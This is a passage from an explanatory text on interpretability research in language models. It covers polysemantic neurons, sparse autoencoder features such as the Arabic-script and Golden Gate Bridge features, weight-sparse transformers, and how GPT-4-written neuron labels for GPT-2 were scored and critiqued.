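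After further experiments, Elhage and colleagues warned that they now doubted an assumption behind their measure. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, and their doubt was strongest for networks designed to have clean strong activations. The 60% is therefore best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations suggest a name.

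Some individual names have better support. In a one-layer network, the researchers could calculate almost directly which next tokens a neuron made more likely. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. It made fragments in mixed upper and lower case more likely and common English words less likely, which fits the label. In larger SoLU networks, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which fired on the English word. They also found a neuron for numbers that count people.

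### Why a neuron may keep two meanings

Anthropic researchers later trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be a combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a network with a single neuron.

The neuron is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and a different token follows each. The network must predict that token from the neuron's state alone. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual measure for training language models. This is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token.

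If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly when the neuron is on, so the loss is 0. When it is off, B, C and D are equally likely and the loss is ln 3. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, so the average is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires on both A and B, two possibilities remain whether it is on or off. The average loss is then

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

An on-off signal gives the most information when it is on half the time, but a unit with a clear name usually fires rarely. Training to lower the loss therefore favours neurons with two meanings, which are harder to name.

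The calculation rests on several assumptions, and changing them affects the conclusion in different ways.

- **The features are equally common.** If A is present on more than 40% of inputs and the others share the rest equally, the neuron does best by firing on A alone. Few features in real text are that common.
- **The neuron is only on or off.** A neuron with four levels could distinguish all four features. This would make sharing even more attractive.
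- **The loss is cross-entropy.** With squared error, both arrangements in this example give a loss of exactly 0.5. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can even favour neurons with one meaning when some features matter more than others. Language models don't train on squared error, but sparse autoencoders do.
- **There are too few neurons.** Three neurons could fire on A, B and C respectively and all stay off for D. The loss would be zero, so the network would gain nothing from giving a neuron two meanings.

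The last assumption matters most for the later work. Nobody knows how many features a language model could use, but if they greatly outnumber its neurons, training still favors having neurons represent several features each, even when few neurons fire at once. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a network's design could not make language models fully monosemantic, and turned to finding features after training.

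### A wide network with eight active neurons

The closest test of that conclusion is *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer has 8,192 neurons. For every token, the layer keeps the eight highest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the average neuron fires on about 0.1% of tokens. The sparse network needed eight times as many neurons to predict the stories as well as an ordinary network with 1,024 neurons per layer.

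The researchers picked 100 neurons at random and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a label for each from its top activating examples. GPT-4o-mini then used only the label to sort 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not. The score is the share it sorted correctly, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
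| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse network scored 43% higher than the ordinary network with equal loss. The proportional gap is larger when scores are measured above chance, at 0.366 against 0.105. The ordinary network with 8,192 neurons had a raw score of only 0.667, so extra width alone does not explain the result.

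A score of 0.866 means that if GPT-4o-mini had sorted every silent example correctly, it would have recognised about 73% of the active ones. GPT-4o-mini may have misjudged some examples, but other errors may come from neurons that also respond to something outside their label. The test also sampled active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so weak activations had little influence on the score, much as in the SoLU ratings. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises.

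This is good evidence that a network trained with cross-entropy can have mostly nameable neurons, which makes Bricken and colleagues' conclusion look too pessimistic in practice. It doesn't refute their calculation, because simple children's stories probably require far fewer features than general text, and 8,192 neurons in each layer may be enough for most of those features. A narrow network with equally sparse activations would be a harder test, but the comparison doesn't include one.

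In a second experiment, the researchers tested what happens when neurons are scarce by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. For each neuron in the smaller layer, they measured how active the original neurons were when it fired. About 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of the total activity. One of the new neurons responded to body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time.

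Superposition is the likelier explanation for this mixing, because the smaller layer trained on squared error, which gives a tie in the four-feature example. The smaller layer also had no limit on how many neurons could be active, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer neurons from the effect of removing the limit.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI mainly limited connections rather than activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. When neurons have so few connections, a computation can't easily be spread across many of them. The researchers also limited activations mildly, to about one in four.

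They measured the size of *circuits*, the parts of a network that perform a given task. Each of their 20 tasks was a choice between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. To find a circuit, they searched for the fewest parts that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar loss.

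The circuit for quotation marks contains only 12 parts and 9 connections, and two of its neurons are easy to name. One is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. The other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit distinguishes flat lists from nested ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the researchers confirmed this in the full network. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same kind of mistake.

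These tests do not show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that fires on A and B, as in the one-neuron example, will look like a perfect detector of A if the task contains only A and C. When Gao and colleagues examined the quotation circuit's parts on the full training data, some had exactly one meaning and others did not. For more complex tasks, they found that concepts were often still spread over several parts that also had other functions. Some neurons also weren't simply on or off. One took three different values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

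Weight-sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the search for circuits can find ones that the original network doesn't really use.

In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights on general text instead of selected tasks. To find when a weight, which is a connection rather than a unit, mattered, they switched it off and had a language model write a short rule for where the predictions changed. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage on new text, restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule covered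 at most half of the text.

In the network from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse network, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Sparse weights made a clear difference, although most of the remaining weights still had no reliable short description.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) raises the possibility that some of this redesign is unnecessary. It traces circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, using sentence openings that require a singular or plural verb. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" continues with "does", not "do".

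About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The preference remained when the researchers fixed all the other neurons at their average values, but almost disappeared when they fixed these 200 instead. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons for the same accuracy. Earlier comparisons had favoured such features, partly because those comparisons used layer outputs, which mix the values of individual neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

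Arora and colleagues also gave a version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron already had a machine-written label, which was roughly "the word 'is' when the text refers to state capitals." Changing only this neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

This shows that a single ordinary neuron can have a strong effect that fits its label. But the experiments measured only how few neurons a task needs and didn't test how many meanings each neuron has. In the Dallas example, the researchers found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The capital neuron may also fire in text unrelated to capitals, which questions about state capitals would never reveal.

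## The Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge features: testing specificity

The capital neuron in Llama fitted its label on 50 questions about state capitals, but only tests on a wide range of ordinary text can show what else makes a unit fire. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran such tests on a feature for Arabic script, which a short program can recognise. About eight months later, Anthropic researchers tried them on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which no list of characters can identify.

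### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. For each token, the neurons' activations form a list of 512 numbers, x. The sparse autoencoder turns x into a longer list of feature activations, f, and then uses f to approximate x.

1. It subtracts a learned constant from each neuron's activation: x̄ = x − b_d.
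2. The encoder computes a weighted sum of these values for each feature and adds a bias. A function called ReLU replaces any negative result with zero: f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e).
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers with a length of 1. It adds up the results and puts the constant back: x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Training adjusts the weights (W_e and W_d) and the biases (b_e and b_d) to minimise the average, over all samples, of

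‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total activation of the m features, weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field's program for photographs minimised the same kind of sum, with a different penalty.

A small example shows why the penalty leads to few active features. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly with the first feature at 3 and the second at 4, for a total feature activation of 7. It could also rebuild them exactly with the third feature alone at 5, which is the better solution because the total is lower.

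The encoder has to keep the first feature inactive in this case, although the first neuron is active. Weights of (1, −0.75) do this because they give 3 − 3 = 0 here but a positive value when only the first neuron is active. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that, in their trained autoencoders, features with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted further apart, which reduced confusion between the features.

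The penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. With λ at 1, the loss for the third feature is (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 4.5 instead of 5. A feature with a true strength below 0.5 would get an activation of zero. A sparse autoencoder therefore tends to understate how strongly a feature is present, and it can miss faint cases.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, each on about 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. They focused on one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Of these features, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. They left both groups out of their overall ratings.

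The autoencoder is trained without feature names or information about which token comes next or how the features affect the network's predictions. Those effects can therefore serve as a separate check on a label chosen from the contexts in which a feature fires.

### Scoring text for Arabic script

Feature 3450 of the 4,096 seemed to fire on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. To check this on millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to score any string of text, s, automatically. They used a log-likelihood ratio:

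log(P(s | Arabic script) ÷ P(s)).

The formula compares how probable the string is in Arabic script with how probable it is in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets equals P(Arabic script | s) ÷ P(Arabic script). This version is easier to compute because a program can look up which characters belong to the script.

If every character in the string is Arabic, the numerator is 1. Arabic script accounts for about 0.13% of the tokens, so the score is log(1 ÷ 0.0013), about 6.6 with natural logarithms. If the string contains any non-Arabic character, the researchers set the numerator to 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a score of about −16.

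The network's vocabulary often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, so some tokens are only fragments of a character. The researchers sampled places where each fragment occurs and counted how often it was part of an Arabic letter. A fragment used for Arabic half the time would score about 6.0. Spaces and punctuation count as non-Arabic even within an Arabic sentence, so the measured specificity is slightly too low if the feature also fires on them.

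Arabic tokens made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, about 620 times their share of the dataset. This percentage rose with activation strength, from 25% among the weakest firings to 98% among those with an activation above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weak firings are far from random, but guessing "Arabic" from one of them would usually be wrong.

In the 81% figure, a firing of 0.1 counts as much as a firing of 8. Bricken and colleagues also weighted each firing by its strength, and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. Suppose that out of 100 firings, the 81 on Arabic text averaged 5 and the other 19 averaged 1. The Arabic firings would contribute 405 and the others 19, so Arabic would account for about 96% of the total. The weighted figure is more relevant to the network's predictions, because in a one-layer network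 a feature's effect grows roughly in proportion to its activation.

### What the feature misses

Bricken and colleagues did not report sensitivity as a percentage. Instead they computed the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score over 40 million tokens, which came to 0.74. A correlation falls when the feature fires in the wrong places and when it stays silent in the right ones. For two signals that are simply on or off, and are on only rarely, it is approximately

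√(specificity × sensitivity).

The imaginary Arabic-script unit with 90% specificity and 81% sensitivity would have a correlation of about 0.85. If the real feature were also either on or off, a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the real feature's activations are graded. A feature could fire on every Arabic token and still have a correlation below 1 because it fired more strongly on some than on others.

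Some of the misses had a clear pattern. In a random sample of text, feature 3450 failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature fired in exactly those places. When a letter was split into two tokens, feature 3450 typically fired only on the second, and a third feature fired on the first. Several features therefore each respond to part of Arabic script, and the label "Arabic script" describes the group better than it describes any one of them.

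Bricken and colleagues thought specificity mattered more than sensitivity for showing that a feature has a single meaning. One of the network's neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a feature fires almost only in one rare context, it can't be polysemantic in this way, however many cases it misses.

### Effects, neurons and a second network

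The researchers next tested whether the feature affected the network's predictions as its label suggests. They first calculated which next tokens it makes more likely. It had almost no effect on most tokens, but clearly boosted a small, separate group, mainly Arabic characters and fragments of them.

They then ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution from the neurons' activations before the network made its prediction. In one short passage of Arabic, this made the network worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts use too. The result was similar when the feature fired about half as strongly. In another language model, ablating the apostrophe feature described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had an equally sensible effect, lowering the prediction of "s" more than that of any other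 token.

In a third test, Bricken and colleagues gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the Arabic feature at the highest value they had observed. The network then generated text that matched the label, although the prompt had nothing to do with Arabic.

No single neuron could have supplied the label "Arabic script". Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons and found only one example containing Arabic script. It belonged to a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English. The feature's direction gives an absolute weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The same neuron was the best match for a Hebrew feature. Two languages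 rarely appear at the same token, so they can share a neuron with little interference.

The feature might still have been an accident of one training run. To check, the researchers trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained another autoencoder on its neurons. One of the new features had a correlation of 0.91 with the original and was more specific when it fired weakly. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two networks had the same design and training text, so this is a mild test of whether different networks develop the same features.

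### DNA, Hebrew and base64

Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of score to examine three more features. For DNA, they treated a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of ¼. They always scored at least two tokens together, because a single token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary English. For base64, they treated each character as a random choice among the encoding's 64 characters.

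| Feature | Correlation with its score | Correlation with its match in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The correlations with the scores vary much more than the correlations between the networks, partly because the scores differ in quality. Many of the DNA feature's apparent errors were errors in its score. The feature fired on "TGG AGT", which the score did not count as DNA because of the space, and on the "5'-" that conventionally comes before a sequence. When Bricken and colleagues checked a sample of disagreements, the feature was right about DNA in all but two, though it sometimes missed the first few tokens of a sequence.

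The base64 score has the opposite fault, because it is too broad. It also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, whose digits and letters A to F are all base64 characters, even though the network has a separate feature for them. A test this broad can make a perfect detector look poor. Suppose a feature fired on all 1,000 base64 tokens in a text and nowhere else, but the score also counted 6,000 hexadecimal tokens as base64. Measured against the score, the feature would have a sensitivity of only one in seven, and the correlation would be √(1 × 1/7), or about 0.38. The token counts are invented, but the result happens to equal the real correlation.

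The real base64 feature misses some base64 because it fires mostly on letters. A second feature fires mostly on digits because of how the network's text is divided into tokens. Two digits in a row usually form one token, so the token after a single digit almost certainly won't start with another digit, and the digit feature predicts this.

The researchers at first found no rule for a third base64 feature, but then noticed that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the feature's top examples and found stretches of readable text, which the other two features' top examples did not contain. The feature seems to fire on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Someone who did not think to decode the strings would probably have concluded that the feature had no meaning of its own.

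In the autoencoder with 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every base64 token. As an autoencoder gets larger, groups of narrower features replace broad ones, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. The label "base64" is therefore accurate for the feature in the small autoencoder, but each of the three features in the larger one has poor sensitivity to base64 because it fires on only some of it.

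### Typical features

Bricken and colleagues chose all four features because they were easy to test. To see how ordinary features compared, they had one person rate a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Their earlier ratings of SoLU neurons had relied on examples that made the neurons fire strongly, so this time they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

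The rater first interpreted the unit from its firings at every level and from the tokens it made more likely. He then gave up to 14 points based on how confident he was in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched the firings in one interval and their effects. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median feature interval got 12 points, while the median neuron got 0, which meant that he couldn't guess what it responded to.

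This is a very large difference, but it rests on one rater, Adam Jermyn, who was an author of the paper. He did not know which units were features, though someone so familiar with both kinds could probably often tell. The equal intervals also overrepresent strong firings. If a unit's maximum is 11 and most of its firings are below 1, the interval containing most of its firings supplies only an eleventh of the evidence. Stronger firings matched the interpretations better than weaker ones, so a random sample would probably have scored lower.

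Later evidence came from people outside the research team. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were. They rated features clearly higher than neurons, and they rated features from the circuits the researchers had found higher than features picked at random.

Neel Nanda, who had also worked on the search for the French neuron, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. In comments that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, he reported that about 4% of the features were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% were spread more widely across neurons.

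The autoencoder might also just find patterns in the text, whatever the network had learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the trained transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the same range of weights. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled transformer's neurons. Many of the resulting features were easy to name because each fired on one token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them.

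A feature that fires on one particular word is weak evidence that a network has learned anything, because a scrambled network has such features too. Features like the one for base64 that encodes readable text are better evidence. But the comparison with the scrambled network was informal and depended on how the researchers interpreted its features.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. It trained autoencoders on the *residual stream* about halfway through the model, rather than on neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and about 65% did not fire at all in a sample of 10 million tokens.

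One of the features fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A program that searches for the bridge's name would miss a description such as "the red bridge north of San Francisco" and wrongly accept a company called Golden Gate Bridge Tours. The researchers therefore had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 texts on which the feature fired, from 0 to 3.

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
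|---|---|
| 0 | It is irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a part away from the firing |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the tokens where the feature fired, or related to text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text where the feature fired |

The researchers also checked some of the judgements by hand. The scale gives more information than a yes-or-no test, but it doesn't set the score at which a firing counts as correct. A passage about another suspension bridge might get a 1 or a 2, which would lower the feature's specificity if a correct firing requires a 3 but raise it if a 1 is enough.

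The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, and Opus rated them highly consistent with the label. The feature also fired more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and on similar bridges and tourist attractions elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the model might use a weak activation to represent a related idea or low confidence, that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

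A feature from the 1-million-feature autoencoder resembles the brain cell that responded to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. It fires on both towers but also on the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel, so "famous towers" is too narrow a label and "popular tourist attractions" fits better. The researchers could learn this because they had far more inputs to check than anyone can show a patient.

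### What a typical firing is about

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, objects to naming the Golden Gate Bridge feature after its strongest firings. It points out that, according to Anthropic's own chart of the scores, the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases. The post also criticises the researchers for showing examples from evenly spaced activation levels, since this hides how few firings are strong.

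One reply to the post argues that activation strength should count, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. It suggests measuring the share of the feature's total activation that falls on text about the bridge, much as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic. This share can differ greatly from the share of firings. For example, a feature might fire 1,000 times: 600 times at strength 1 on unrelated text, 300 times at strength 3 on other landmarks, and 100 times at strength 10 on the bridge. The bridge would then account for 10% of the firings but 40% of the total activation (1,000 of 2,500 units).

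Both sides are partly right, because the name is accurate for strong firings and poor for typical ones. A label that included a threshold, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, when the activation is above half its maximum", would answer most of the objection. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the rebuilt activations much less accurate. But a threshold doesn't explain what the weak firings do, and other parts of the model may use them, according to the same reply.

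The researchers did not claim that their chosen features were typical. They applied the same scale to random features and to random neurons from the preceding layer, and found that the features were significantly more specific. They also compared a random subset of features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

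The LessWrong post calls a correlation of 0.3 surprisingly high, because a simulation with random numbers never reached 0.02. That result shows that features and neurons are related, as expected when both respond to the same text. But at 0.3, a neuron accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the variation in a feature, so the neuron could not replace the feature.

### Pictures and other languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. This is strong evidence that the feature represents the bridge rather than the words "Golden Gate". Anthropic reports that features for people, places and other things, such as the scientist Rosalind Franklin and the element lithium, also respond to both images and text.

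Sensitivity was harder to measure because the researchers had no unbiased way to sample all text about the bridge. Searching for the name would have missed indirect references, and a language model asked to write examples might have written mostly obvious ones. Instead, they did a basic check using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in every example.

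This rules out a feature that recognises only the English name. But every sentence was a definition of the bridge, about the easiest case possible, so the check doesn't measure how often the feature fires on a passing mention in a novel or on a description that never names the bridge. The researchers found the Arabic feature's misses because they could look at Arabic text of every kind.

### Holding the feature at a high value

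The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by *steering*, or holding a feature at a chosen value while the model writes. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had chosen both labels only from the contexts in which the features fired, so steering tested the labels separately, and the results supported both.

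They also tried a simpler way to find directions for a few other concepts, which was to take texts with and without each concept and subtract the model's activations on one group from those on the other. They could not interpret the top activating examples of any of these directions, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. The comparison used very few examples for each concept, so the simpler method might work with more data.

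The test with the bridge feature is also limited, because the feature never reaches 10 times its maximum in normal use. In the one-layer network, a feature's effect is roughly proportional to its activation, so an exaggerated value shows a larger version of the normal effect. Claude 3 Sonnet has many layers, and later ones may respond to an extreme value in ways they wouldn't to an ordinary one. The LessWrong post suggests steering with a tenth of the maximum instead, which would be closer to the weak activations whose meaning is disputed.

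### Narrowing a label with counterexamples

Researchers can sometimes learn more about a label from a few well-chosen inputs than from a thousand graded ones. In one example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a feature fired on a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The researchers tried a series of possible labels.

- If the label were "errors in Python", the feature should stay silent on the same mistake in other programming languages. It fired in C and in Scheme.
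- If it were "spelling mistakes", the feature should fire on "rihgt" in ordinary English. It stayed silent in a set of walking directions with that misspelling.
- If it were "spelling mistakes in code", the feature should ignore other bugs. It fired on a division by zero and on a function call with an invalid number.

The researchers settled on the label "errors in code", and the feature's top examples supported it. These included bugs as varied as adding text to a number and writing to an invalid memory address. The label describes what the feature fires on, but the researchers did not claim that it fires on every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features represent errors too.

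The steering results fitted the label. Setting the feature to three times its maximum activation made the model predict an error message for a program that had no bug. At −5 times the maximum, the model was given a program with a real bug and predicted the output of the corrected version. The negative value is even more artificial than the large positive one, because a feature's activation can't be negative after ReLU.

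The researchers tested a feature for addition with pairs of nearly identical programs. It fired on the name of a function that returned x + y but not when the function returned x × y. It also fired when a function did no arithmetic itself but called another function that added. The researchers then held the feature at five times its maximum and prompted the model for the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

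## GPT-2's neurons named by GPT-4, and how machine-written labels are scored

Anthropic's researchers reached the label "errors in code" by trying counterexamples by hand, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to help score those labels.

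### Predicting a neuron from its label

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run a large collection of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly, with the activations, and ask for a short label.
3. Give a separate copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, only the label and some other excerpts. For each token it assigns probabilities to the numbers from 0 to 10, and their weighted average is the predicted activation.
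4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the label's score.

A label can miss much of what a neuron responds to and still score well. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 4), and the label leads the simulator to predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). The correlation is 0.875, although the label accounts for only one of the two firings. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, and the missed firing lowers it only a little because it was weaker.

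Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The score is

1 − (change with predicted activations) ÷ (change with the neuron fixed at its average).

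A perfect label scores 1, and a label no more useful than the average scores 0. Running this test on every neuron took too much compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI's post of the same title reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 reached 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations, compared with 64% at 0.8. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly.

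Low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, since a polysemantic neuron may have no good short label. Bills and colleagues tested this by looking for directions in layer 10 that were easier to label than single neurons. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 label each one, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated. The average score rose to 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Part of the gain is built into the method, because it fits the direction to the label as well as the label to the direction. Still, the result was an early sign that neurons were the wrong units to label, and researchers working on sparse autoencoders later that year took the same view.

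### How good the best labels were

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels picked at random from the best-scoring ones, the roughly 1,700 (0.6% of the total) with a score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers tested whether the neuron fired on these sentences. They also checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. In a second test, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those places fitted the label.

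The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of their firings were on such phrases. In the terms used for the Arabic feature, sensitivity was 64% and specificity 50%. Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they treat the label as the detector and the neuron's firing as the thing to detect. Other papers may swap the two terms, so readers comparing results have to check how each paper defines them.

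A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not in one about grocery shopping on Thursday. Another neuron, whose label described the word "most" and words of comparison, fired on "a singular event for most people" but not on "the most talented artist".

The test is stricter than the original score in one way, because it counts any activation above zero as a firing, however weak. But in the failures on Thursday and "most talented", the neuron didn't fire at all where it should have according to its label, so weak firings don't explain them.

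Labels with higher GPT-4 scores did no better in this test. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.1, though all 300 labels had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would make a relationship hard to detect. Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the excerpts used for the original score, five where the neuron fired most strongly and five picked at random. For example, GPT-4 might label a neuron "the years 2000 and 2001" when it fires only on "2000". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so this half-wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

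EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes the same point about a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The OpenAI researchers knew of the problem, and their paper credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

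Huang and colleagues then asked whether someone could use the labels to choose which neurons to change to alter the model's behaviour. They used tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They recorded a neuron's value while the model read the same sentence with 2000, then inserted that value while it read the sentence with 2023. If the neuron encoded the year, the model should answer 2001.

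Huang and colleagues did this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, ranking the neurons for each concept by GPT-4 score and changing the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks this worked about as well as changing neurons picked at random, and only the number labels did better than chance. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences worked far better than either, so neurons for these concepts existed, but the labels had identified the wrong ones. They never found a task on which changing one neuron was enough, which makes the capital neuron that Arora and colleagues later found in Llama more striking.

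Many labels are also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language, such as a computer program. That would work for Arabic script, but it is hard to see how a program would define sarcasm.

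### Detection and fuzzing

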